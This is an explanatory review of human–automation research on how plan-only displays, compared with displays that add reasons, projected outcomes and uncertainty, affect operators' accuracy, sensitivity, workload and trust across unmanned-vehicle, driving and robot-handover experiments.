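# Showing operators only the intended plan: how limited explanations affect human–automation performance

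## What operators are shown and how their performance is measured

Automation transparency is the information a display gives an operator about what an automated system is doing, why, and with what expected result. The operator is whoever uses, supervises or monitors the system, such as a soldier directing unmanned vehicles or a technician in a power-plant control room. Many systems offer little of this information. A plan-only display shows what the automation intends or recommends, but not its reasons, the projected outcomes or how likely the advice is to be right. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments on how showing more information affects operators' decisions. Much of this work is military, including nine of the 17 experiments in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*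 (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

In one such task, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose one of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. A map showed a search area and the vehicles' routes to it. The better vehicle had the better combination of travel time, fuel use and difficulty of detection, with these criteria weighted differently from mission to mission. One criterion might carry 80% of the weight on an easy mission, while two might carry 45% each on a hard one. Rain and other conditions along a route could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. A decision aid, meaning automation that recommends an option which a person then accepts or rejects, labelled its recommended vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. Participants had 25 seconds to choose. Plan A was wrong on a quarter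 of the missions, so the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its advice is correct, was 75%.

Every participant worked with two versions of the screen. The sparser version showed only the recommendation and a table of the three criteria, with taller rows for those given more weight. The fuller version also marked which vehicle scored better on each criterion and showed the aid's calculated scores in bar graphs, with a symbol for each condition included in the calculation and the amount it had added or subtracted. An attentive participant could use these details to catch errors. For example, the rain symbol was missing above the bar if the aid had left out the rain, and the number was wrong if the aid had miscalculated the rain's effect. An error did not always mean that the recommendation was wrong, because the experimenters also planted errors in a tenth of the missions with correct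 advice, too small to change which vehicle was better.

The main argument for showing operators more is that they might catch errors, but there are practical reasons to show less. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, point out that in real operations a fuller display may clutter the screen and take significant time to load. Operators may also not want it. The paper's two experiments tested 73 and 88 students, who used an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants could call up the fuller display on any mission and did so on about 41% of them, even though it added no clutter or delay. In the first experiment, they tended to ask for it on missions they had rated as harder.

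Showing operators more information could increase or reduce their workload, the mental effort a task demands. They have more to read, but van de Merwe and colleagues note that an operator who would otherwise have to reconstruct the aid's calculation may find the job easier when the calculation is on the screen. The amount of information on a display is therefore a poor guide to how hard the display is to use, and the kind of information matters a good deal.

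### The SAT model and Lyons's model

The most widely used classification of that content comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a three-level model, usually abbreviated to SAT. Its structure comes from the engineer Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The table below pairs each level with a screen element that Chen and colleagues describe and with wording from experiments reviewed in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017). Hawk and Panther are unmanned vehicles.

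| SAT level | Content | Screen element | Wording in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's current state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed line on a map for the proposed route, which turns solid once the operator confirms it | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints on it | Vehicle icons that are larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, with opacity showing how well it suits the task | "Panther has pedestrian avoidance technology" |
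| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | A timeline of how long each vehicle will take; wide margins around a projected path where its execution is uncertain | "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest" |

The Level 2 icons help an operator understand the automation's rationale, meaning its reasons for its plan. If the aid proposes sending a distant vehicle when another is much closer to the target, the plan looks like a mistake on a Level 1 display. On a Level 2 display, the operator can see at a glance from the nearer vehicle's faint icon that it lacks the right equipment.

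The levels are not cleanly separated. Chen and colleagues list the automation's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They treat a graphic of the fuel a plan would consume as part of the rationale, though it is also a forecast. Researchers also disagree about what counts as Level 1, so readers can learn little from the phrase "low transparency" without a description of the screen. The original scheme would put confidence information, the automation's stated probability that its advice is right, under Level 3. Tatasciore and colleagues prefer to keep it separate because, in their view, a probability doesn't explain how the automation reached its answer.

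Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposes an earlier and broader classification. In it, a robot should convey four things to the people working with it: its general purpose (the intentional model), its current task and progress (the task model), how it reaches decisions (the analytical model) and what it detects around it (the environment model). For example, someone who thinks a search-and-rescue robot is on its way home would think it was faulty if it hovered over one spot to check for signs of life. The classification also includes the robot's information about the humans. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task, and the human state model covers conditions such as whether the operator is tired or overloaded. Few experimenters have based displays on this classification. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, eight of the 17 studies used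 the SAT model and one used Lyons's.

Chen and colleagues did not intend each level to require the one before it. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning (Level 2). A later account of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the three levels as independent. The experiments, however, mostly add the levels in order. The 2018 account reports a study of a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, in which the displays showed Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, all three levels, or all three plus uncertainty. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared Levels 1 and 2 with all three, and left out Level 1 alone because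 it had consistently done badly in earlier work.

Experimenters have seldom tested a display with Levels 1 and 3 only, so most results cannot separate the effect of the reasons (Level 2) from the effect of the projected outcomes (Level 3). When a display with all three levels beats one with only Level 1, as in the two-vehicle task, the gain may come from the reasons, the projected outcomes, or the combination. Adding Level 3 to a display that already has Level 2 shows what projections contribute for operators who have the reasons, which may differ from what they would contribute for operators who do not.

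### Scoring accepted and rejected advice

When advice is either right or wrong and the operator either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues describe them using terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals.

- Accepting correct advice is a hit. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts.
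- Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects.
- Accepting wrong advice is misuse. Its rate, the false acceptance rate, is one minus the correct rejection rate.
- Rejecting correct advice is disuse. Its rate is one minus the hit rate.

If there are only two vehicles to choose from, an operator who rejects the wrong one must pick the right one. But if the operator has to devise an alternative, there is a fifth possible outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad plan. Chen and colleagues class this simply as error.

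An operator's hit rate may rise because the operator has become better at telling good advice from bad, or is just agreeing more often. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that the proportion of correct decisions also mixes up these two causes. Signal detection theory separates them by assuming that each recommendation strikes the operator as more or less plausible, and that the operator accepts anything above some personal threshold. Correct recommendations seem more plausible on average, but they overlap with incorrect ones. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both hits and false acceptances. To gain hits while cutting false acceptances, the operator has to reduce the overlap by seeing more clearly what makes a recommendation right or wrong.

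Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point at which the two distributions cross:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong, and larger values mean better discrimination. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing with the advice.

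The measures have to be read together, as a hypothetical example shows. Two operators each complete 100 missions with an aid that is right on 75 of them, and a third accepts whatever the aid proposes.

| Operator | Correct advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 69 (92%) | 17 (68%) | 86% | 1.87 | −0.47 |
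| Accepts everything | 75 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 75% | 0 by convention | strongly negative |

Operator B has higher overall accuracy and sensitivity than operator A but accepts eight wrong plans, compared with A's five. Most of B's lead in accuracy comes from a tendency to agree with the aid. Some tendency to agree is sensible because the aid is right three times in four, but A has none. If A kept the same sensitivity but leaned towards agreement as far as the aid's reliability warrants, A's accuracy would rise to about 84%, closing about four of the six percentage points between them.

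Which operator an employer should prefer depends on how much damage each type of error does. Operator A makes 15 errors of disuse (rejecting a right plan) and 5 of misuse (accepting a wrong one), while operator B makes 6 and 8. B has the higher overall accuracy, but A is the better operator if accepting a wrong plan does more than three times the damage of rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy weights the two errors equally, which may well be inappropriate when accepting a wrong plan sends a vehicle into danger and rejecting a right one only wastes some fuel.

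Accuracy also has to be compared with the score from accepting everything the aid proposes. That score is 75% here, so both operators' judgement improves accuracy. If the aid were right on 90 missions in 100, the same hit and correct rejection rates would give B just under 90%, no better than accepting everything, while A would stay at 80%. This makes accuracy percentages hard to compare between experiments whose aids differ in reliability.

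The other baseline is the operator working alone. Before using the aid, participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment practised on 20 missions without it and chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. Weighting their later hit and correct rejection rates by the aid's 75% reliability gives an accuracy of roughly 82% with the sparser display and 86% with the fuller one. With the sparser display, participants using the aid therefore did about as well as they had alone in practice. Twenty practice missions at the start of a two-hour session are a rough baseline, but they allow a useful comparison that is missing from experiments that only compare displays.

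Sensitivity has weaknesses too. It is independent of bias only if both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that researchers cannot check this from accept-or-reject decisions and would have to collect graded ratings instead. Small numbers are a more common problem. In the second experiment of Tatasciore and colleagues, each display came with 50 missions and an aid that was 80% reliable, so there were ten wrong recommendations per display. A single decision on one of these changes a participant's correct rejection rate by ten percentage points, and it is quite possible to score 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. This keeps d′ finite but distorts it somewhat. For example, the operator described earlier who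 accepts everything gets a d′ of about 0.42 despite not discriminating at all.

### Situation awareness, workload and trust

In some tasks, such as the one in the study of the supply-carrying robot, operators have nothing to accept or reject. Participants in that study watched for threats while monitoring the robot's display, and the researchers measured situation awareness by asking them questions about the robot. The standard procedure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which usually involves stopping the simulation, blanking the screen and having the participant answer from memory. Researchers can separately score the questions about what the robot is doing, why it is doing it and what state it will be in later, which correspond to Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Researchers still need hit and correct rejection rates alongside these scores, because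 a participant can do well on all the questions and still make a poor decision.

Workload scores come mostly from operators' own ratings. With the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, participants in the two-vehicle task had five seconds after each mission to rate their effort from 1 to 10. These ratings can show that one mission was hard even if the rest of the session was easy. The NASA Task Load Index is slower and more detailed, and gives one score for a whole block. Participants rate six aspects of the work, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, from 0 to 100. They then compare the aspects in all 15 possible pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to the workload. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how many times each aspect was chosen. Physical measures are rarer; one study that van de Merwe and colleagues cite measured pupil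 diameter.

Trust scores also come from questionnaires. In the two-vehicle experiments, participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with six statements such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". A higher score does not necessarily mean that the display is better. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not expect trust to rise with transparency. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches the automation's reliability, so a display that reveals that an aid is unreliable should lower trust.

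In the 2024 experiment, participants trusted the aid more with the fuller display but caught its mistakes no more often. Average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60. Participants accepted about 91% of correct recommendations, up from 86%, and their sensitivity improved. But they rejected 73% of wrong recommendations, against 72% before, a difference well within chance. Their response bias, c, moved from −0.25 to −0.39, further toward agreeing with the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues connect this pattern with automation bias, the tendency to follow advice instead of checking it. A trust questionnaire filled in at the end of a block of 100 missions cannot show this pattern, because it does not separate the missions on which the aid was right from those on which it was wrong.

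## The intended plan on its own

A plan-only display leaves out reasons, projected outcomes and confidence. It might show only the name of a vehicle to send or a dashed route on a map, but even a flight plan with forty waypoints is plan-only if nothing on the screen explains the choice of route or forecasts how the flight will go.

### Displays that resemble a plan

A status display shows the automation's present condition, such as a robot's position or battery charge. Operators can sometimes infer the plan from it, for example when a robot is rolling towards the only door in a room, but they may guess wrong. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) used augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a person's view of their surroundings, to compare a 3D model of a mobile robot with the same model plus the robot's intended motion. On a seven-point scale, participants rated collision risk at 2.3 on average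 with the intended motion and 2.8 without it. They also rated the fuller version higher for preventing collisions (6.3 against 5.7). These ratings reflect how safe people felt, which may not match how well they avoid the robot.

A recommendation is no longer plan-only if the screen also shows how the aid weighed its criteria, because that gives the operator part of the rationale. In Tatasciore and colleagues' two-vehicle task, even the sparser "low transparency" screen used taller rows for the criteria that mattered more. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, used nearly the same task but counted the taller rows as additional information and left them off their barest screen.

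A path drawn ahead of a vehicle may show either the route the automation plans to follow or a projected outcome, which is where it predicts the vehicle will end up given wind, traffic or its own errors. The two can look identical on a map. They are practically the same for a robot arm bolted to a table, but may be some distance apart for a drone in a crosswind.

Plans also differ in how much of the action they cover. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app with separate modes for a robot's destination, its planned route, and a moving virtual copy of the robot surrounded by a buffer zone. The destination and the route are both plans, but only the route would show that the robot is going to reach someone standing halfway along it.

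Finally, a message such as "Car is braking" announces an action that is under way or about to start. The operator has no proposal to consider and little time to prepare. Timing seems to affect how people receive such messages. DBusiness reports in *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that University of Michigan researchers found explanations raised trust only when they came before the car acted. The finding doesn't show whether people drove or supervised any better.

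Experimenters have used several of these displays as the low end of a transparency scale. The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes the following examples.

| Task | What the sparser display or message contained | What kind of information this is |
|---|---|---|
| Managing unmanned vehicles | Basic plan information | Plan |
| Monitoring a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers | The robot's current resource levels | Status |
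| Monitoring the automated start-up of a nuclear plant | Process parameters, from which operators had to work out what was going on | Raw data |
| Monitoring and controlling a robot as it moves around | "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left" | Action with a reason |

In the last of these, the fuller message added the purpose of avoiding a collision, but operators' situation awareness did not improve. The sparser message already contained the reason, and most people can work out why a robot would turn away from an obstacle, so this result does not show that a plan alone is enough.

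### Two comparisons that answer different questions

To find out whether a plan helps operators, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see no plan. They need a separate comparison, between people who see only the plan and people who see the plan and something more, to find out whether the plan is all operators need. Operators could do far better with the plan than without it and still accept mistakes that a fuller display would have exposed.

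Most of the research addresses only whether more information is better. All 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review compared less transparent displays with more transparent ones. Some studies have no comparison. The 58 people who tested the phone app scored an average of 86.5% on questions about the robot's goals, obstacles and safe zones. NYU Tandon says they were significantly better at anticipating the robot, but it gives no score for people without the app, and some of the questions might have been easy to answer without it.

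### Recommendations with and without further information

The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues is unusual because it allows both comparisons. In it, 142 students at the University of Western Australia chose between two unmanned vehicles on each of 120 missions, 60 with a recommendation and 60 without. They had up to a minute to decide, and they then saw whether they had chosen correctly. The aid was right on 82.5% of missions.

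The researchers also divided the students into three groups by what else the screen showed. All three groups saw the raw figures for the three criteria, the criteria's percentage weights and the conditions along each route. One group of 46 saw nothing more. The 48 students given "medium" additional information also saw the taller rows and bar graphs of the aid's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. The 48 given "high" additional information saw all of this and how the aid had reached each score, as on the fuller screen in the 2024 experiment.

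When the group with no additional information received recommendations, they saw only the plan, without a reason for it. The recommended vehicle appeared larger than the other and had a yellow outline. These students still had all the raw figures, so they could work out the right answer. Operators who have a plan but no independent data would be in a weaker position, and the experiment does not cover them.

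Across all three groups, accuracy was 89% with recommendations and 85% without, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The table breaks these figures down and adds the average time students took to make correct decisions. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's reported averages, group sizes and effect sizes.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
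| No additional information | about 84–85%; about 14.3 seconds | about 86%; about 14.2 seconds |
| Medium or high additional information | 86%; 18.9 seconds | 91%; 17.0 seconds |

The plan-only display was about five percentage points worse than the same recommendation with more information. This difference is half a standard deviation (d = 0.50, p = .01), conventionally considered a medium effect. Sensitivity and the tendency to agree with the aid were also higher with the additional information.

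It is less clear how much better the plan-only display was than nothing. Gegoff and colleagues' planned comparisons do not include this one, so the best guide available is the estimates, which suggest a gain of only one or two percentage points and no saving of time. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, and students in all three groups had averaged 86% when they practised without any aid. Students with the plan-only display therefore did slightly better than the aid alone and about as well as unaided students in practice. Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar result with the sparser screen in their 2024 experiment.

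The paper also concludes that additional information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, but the evidence for this difference is weak. In separate tests, the improvement was statistically significant with recommendations; without them, accuracy rose by only a point or two, which could easily have been chance. One effect can be significant and another not even when the two are about the same size, so showing that additional information helps more alongside recommendations requires comparing the two improvements directly. That comparison, a test for an interaction between information and recommendations, gave p = .28. If additional information were equally useful in both cases, a difference at least this large would still appear in more than a quarter of experiments.

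The word "only" in the paper's conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The interaction test looked for any difference among three levels of information, while the claim is about having some information or none, so a more focused test would have had more power. But even if the whole interaction lay in that one contrast, its p-value would be about .11. The data do support the narrower finding that students with recommendations did better when they had additional information. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance to check whether earlier results would replicate, and those results did replicate.

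The same caution applies to reading the table from left to right. Recommendations appear to add five points for students with additional information and one or two for those without, but this difference is the same interaction. The experiment can't establish that a recommendation without additional information is nearly useless.

A difference in procedure makes the five-point gap harder to interpret. After each mission, students with additional information had to judge whether it was accurate, and then saw on the computer whether they were right. Students without it saw a blank screen for the same few seconds. The first group therefore had a reason to look for errors in every mission, and regular training in finding them. Some of their advantage may have come from this routine, so operators with the same display but no such routine might do less well.

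Gegoff and colleagues had expected students to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Students did correctly judge whether the information was accurate slightly more often without recommendations (94% of missions) than with them (93%). The difference is statistically significant (p = .04) but too small to matter much in practice. It may also understate the effect of having no recommendation, because the bar graphs were close to being recommendations themselves. When one criterion carried 80% of the weight, the vehicle with the shorter bar for that criterion was usually the one the aid would have chosen.

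Students made correct decisions fastest with the plan-only display. Averaged over missions with and without recommendations, these decisions took 14.2 seconds with no additional information, 15.7 with the high level and 19.9 with the medium level. Extra information therefore added 1.5 seconds per decision at the high level but nearly six at the medium level, so a comparison with the medium level alone would exaggerate the plan-only display's advantage. Students also rated their workload higher at the medium level (59 out of 100) than at the high level (53). The most detailed display was quicker and easier to use than the one that gave only the aid's final scores, perhaps because students could check a symbol and a number without redoing the sum.

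### A car that says what it is doing

In a driving simulator, the operator is busy with part of the task while the automation handles another. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 university students in the front half of a Ford Mustang facing three large screens. Each drove a 12-kilometre course through city, suburbs and highway, which took about half an hour. The students steered and drove normally, but if debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, the car braked by itself. About a second earlier, depending on the group, a recorded voice gave one of three messages or none at all:

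- what the car was doing: "Car is braking"
- why it was doing it: "Obstacle ahead"
- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Koo and colleagues call the first of these a "how" message. The students who heard only this message drifted over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. Among students who did not hear what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference. The researchers conclude that telling drivers what the car is doing without telling them why leads to dangerous driving.

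The gap between the two averages is large, at about 1.3 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size. But it comes from one of six measures of driving, and the researchers found no significant effect on the other five (collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs and driving time). With six measures, there is a fair chance that at least one will show an effect by luck. The usual strict correction (dividing the .05 threshold by the number of tests) would require a p-value below about .008. The reported interaction, F(1, 60) = 6.92, corresponds to a p-value of about .011, which misses that threshold and is also slightly above the "p < 0.01" printed in the paper.

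The evidence that "Car is braking" was worse than silence is also incomplete. The paper describes the students who heard only this announcement as driving worse than the others, but it gives the silent group's average only in a graph and reports no separate test of the difference. The experiment is better evidence that the announcement alone was worse than the announcement with a reason.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the announcement encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, so they paid less attention to steering, which the car was not controlling. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure attention or feelings of responsibility. It may also matter that "Obstacle ahead" is a hazard warning as well as a reason for braking, so it would be useful even to a driver whose car had no automatic brakes. "Car is braking" repeats what drivers could already tell from the simulator's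 braking sound and the force on the pedal. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of explaining the braking from the effect of warning about a hazard.

The results for drivers' attitudes are harder to use. Students rated the car more favourably when they heard the reason (24.3 against 21.4 on the paper's scale of acceptance). The authors also write that drivers felt worst when they heard both parts, so the safest message was unpopular. However, higher emotion scores are supposed to mean that people felt better, and the group described as feeling worst scored higher (15.6) than the group described as feeling best (11.8). Either higher scores actually meant feeling worse, or the authors' conclusion is backwards. The statistical test is also misprinted, since F(1, 60) = 5.90 gives a p-value of about .02 and the paper has "p < 0.001".

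This is rather indirect evidence about plan-only displays in general, because the drivers could not approve or veto the braking and one second was hardly enough to plan around it. A car that showed its intended lane change ten seconds ahead would give its driver much more time to plan.

### Robots that show where they will move

People who share a workspace with a robot often need to know what it plans to do. For example, a worker reaching across a table wants to know where the robot's arm will be, but has little use for the reasons behind the movement.

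In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to predict whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements under three conditions. With no display, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. With a desktop monitor, they saw the arm's planned positions together with a 3D scan of the table and could change the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. With a headset, they saw the planned positions overlaid on the real table and could walk around to look from different angles.

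| Display | Correct predictions | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 60% | 0.82 | not comparable |
| Plan on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 seconds |
| Plan overlaid on the table | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 seconds |

The overlay clearly beat both alternatives and reduced the time per judgement by 38% compared with the monitor. (The abstract gives 62%, which is the share of time remaining.) Showing the plan on the monitor did not significantly improve accuracy or sensitivity over showing no plan. The plan was therefore of little use to participants unless they could see it where it would be carried out.

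The comparison with no plan is flawed because everyone did that version first. Practising on the same 14 movements could have inflated the later scores with both the monitor and the headset. But practice is unlikely to explain the overlay's success, because the researchers alternated the order of the monitor and the headset. Both benefited from the earlier practice, yet only the headset produced a large improvement.

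Seeing a robot's plan can also help people work around its mistakes. In Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues' *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021), 16 people handed an eight-centimetre cube to a robot arm. They wore a headset in every trial, but it displayed graphics in only half. The graphics were an outline of the cube where the robot estimated it to be and a faint image of the gripper in its planned position. In some trials the researchers altered the robot's estimate, shifting it by about ten centimetres and tilting it. The robot then reached for the wrong place, and the person had to move the cube into its grip.

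Without the added errors, four handovers failed with the graphics and four without them. With the added errors, four failed with the graphics and ten without them, while 48 succeeded in each condition. This pattern is consistent with people using the display to correct for the robot's errors, but the numbers are small. If each attempt is treated as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The questionnaire provided stronger evidence of a difference. Participants' agreement that they trusted the robot to do the right thing averaged 3.9 out of 5 with the graphics and 3.1 without them, and they also reported understanding its goals better with the graphics.

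The outline of the cube showed what the robot had perceived, so the display was not purely a plan. The image of the gripper alone would probably have been enough for this task, since a person needed only the gripper's position to put the cube in the right place.

People can only use a plan that they understand. In a hallway experiment described in *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), a robot used LED turn signals to show which way it would move as a person approached. The hallway was 1.85 metres wide, and the robot always turned left, although most people habitually pass on the right. It started its turn when the person was too close to change course, so anyone who wanted to avoid it had to respond to the signal. Participants did not understand the signal, and it did not help them get past. Apparently, few people expect a turn signal on a robot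 in a corridor, even though drivers see them every day on the road.

A clear display of the plan can have drawbacks if it attracts the user's attention. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room set up to resemble a collapsed building. The robot went ahead to find the tables where the person was needed. Half the participants followed its progress through augmented-reality glasses and half on a phone, and both displays included red arrows for the next 4.5 metres of the robot's planned path. The researchers occasionally paused the task to ask about the robot and the surroundings, which included hazards such as a remote-controlled car and an overhead obstacle.

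People with the glasses were better at answering questions about what the robot was currently doing, but no better at explaining or predicting its behaviour. They were also no more aware of their surroundings, although they did not have to look down at a phone. Eye tracking suggested that the attention they saved by not consulting a map went to the graphics instead of the room. Since everyone could see the plan, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having one. It does suggest that placing a plan in a person's line of sight may make them more aware of the robot but not of anything else.

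### When a plan should be enough

These experiments suggest that a plan alone should suffice when people have to coordinate with the automation but not judge whether it is right. Someone handing a cube to a robot needs to know where the gripper will close. If the robot has misjudged the cube's position, an explanation of the error would take time to read and would not change where the person's hand should go. In the two-vehicle task, the student had to decide whether the aid had made a mistake and could not tell that from the name of a vehicle.

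Participants in Rosen and colleagues' experiment had to judge the robot's plan, and they could do so because they could see whether the planned arm motion passed through a block, which meant a collision. A plan may be enough even for judging the automation if the operator can compare it directly with whatever makes it good or bad. That is much harder when the best option depends on a weighted calculation or on information that only the automation has.

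None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by having the same people coordinate with a machine and check its decisions, once with a plan-only display and once with a fuller one. If the explanation is right, the extra information should help much more with checking than with coordinating.

In practice the two jobs can overlap. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) programmed a robot to meet a person at one of four places to collect an object. If the person is heading for one place and another would be closer for the robot, the robot veers towards the closer one so that the person might notice and change course. For someone with no preference, the movement is useful notice of where to go. But someone who chose the original place for a good reason has received a recommendation, and cannot tell from the robot's path whether it takes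 that reason into account. If the person keeps going, the robot slows down and asks which place they would prefer.

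## Adding the reasons for a plan

A person who sees a robot veer towards a new meeting point can tell where it is heading but not why, and they would need the reasons to judge the change. Several experiments have added information to a plan-only display, which makes them the most direct tests of whether reasons help operators decide.

### Reasons, plans and projected outcomes

A rationale gives a reason for or against a plan, such as a fact about the surroundings (fog on the main road), a limit on what a vehicle can do, or the priority the aid gives to speed over fuel use.

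A projected outcome, such as an arrival in nine minutes, can also be a reason for a plan, since arriving sooner is a good reason to send one vehicle instead of another. The two are still worth separating because one can be right when the other is wrong. For example, an aid may correctly take fog into account but badly underestimate the delay it causes. An operator who sees only that the aid considered fog would not notice the error. If the operator sees only the predicted arrival time, they can't tell whether it allows for fog.

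### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct a team of unmanned vehicles in a simulated military task. Before each mission, the students received four messages, such as patrol reports and updates on the commander's intentions, of which two were relevant. The aid then proposed two plans, with Plan A as the top recommendation and Plan B as the second choice. Every student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block.

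Plan A was wrong on three of the eight missions in a block, so the aid was only 62.5% reliable. The errors came from factors the aid's reasoning had left out, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted. The student had to notice the omission and choose Plan B.

The displays were cumulative, meaning that each included everything on the one before it:

- The plan-only display showed which vehicles would do what.
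- The next display added the factors behind the recommendation, including speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. These appeared in a text box and as a wheel divided into wedges, whose sizes and colours represented the different factors.
- The fullest display also showed what the aid was unsure about. A wedge or vehicle icon became see-through, and a line of text gave the details, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

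Bhaskara reports the hit and correct rejection rates for the two fuller displays, and the gains from each step. Subtracting those gains gives the plan-only rates in the table. The last two columns are calculated from group averages, so they are approximate.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | 68% | 0.8 |
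| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 |

The reasons raised both rates by statistically significant amounts, 11 and 12 percentage points, so the students were better at telling good plans from bad ones and were not simply agreeing more often. In the 2024 two-vehicle experiment, by contrast, the fuller display made students more likely to accept correct advice but no more likely to reject wrong advice.

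The source of the errors may explain the difference. In the two-vehicle task, students had to find mistakes in the aid's calculation. In Mercado and colleagues' task, the student had information that the aid had not used, so a list of the aid's reasons could show what was missing. If the aid recommended Plan A for its speed, and the student had just read that the commander cared most about coverage, the mismatch would be fairly easy to spot. With only the plan on the screen, the student would have had to guess which factors the aid had used.

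As Bhaskara notes, the supporting information in the experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The students' results therefore don't show how well an operator would cope with false reasons. An aid that misread its sensors would give false reasons that looked just as sensible as the accurate ones in the experiment.

Adding uncertainty had a different effect from adding reasons. The correct rejection rate rose by another 14 points, while the hit rate rose by only two, which was not significant. The warnings do not seem to have made students suspicious of everything the aid proposed, since that should have lowered the hit rate. It probably helped that the warnings were specific. A line about fog and speed gives the student a weak point in the aid's reasoning to think about. It is not confidence information, because it gives no probability that Plan A is right.

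Students did not take significantly longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload did not increase. They found both fuller displays more usable than the plan-only one. They trusted the aid's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust in how it analysed information did not change.

These results have two weaknesses. Each block had only three wrong recommendations, so a student's correct rejection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The experiment also had no condition without an aid, so it is unknown how students would have done by themselves. Accepting Plan A every time would have given 62.5% accuracy, about six percentage points less than students achieved with the plan-only display.

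### The follow-up by Stowers and colleagues

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar aid in a base-defence task. The basic display mapped the vehicles' locations and proposed routes. A second version added the aid's reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in the plans. Participants performed better with the fuller versions, and their trust was better calibrated. Their workload did not rise significantly, but they took longer to decide.

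The research programme's own overview, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describes the work differently, which makes the evidence less straightforward. According to the overview, Stowers and colleagues replicated Mercado and colleagues' experiment without a plan-only display. Their sparsest display already included reasons, the next added projected outcomes, and the fullest added uncertainty.

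According to the overview, the change was meant to separate uncertainty from other projections. Mercado and colleagues had treated both as part of the third SAT level, so their experiment could not show whether uncertainty alone improved performance. The replication again had three conditions, and giving uncertainty its own condition meant dropping the plan-only one.

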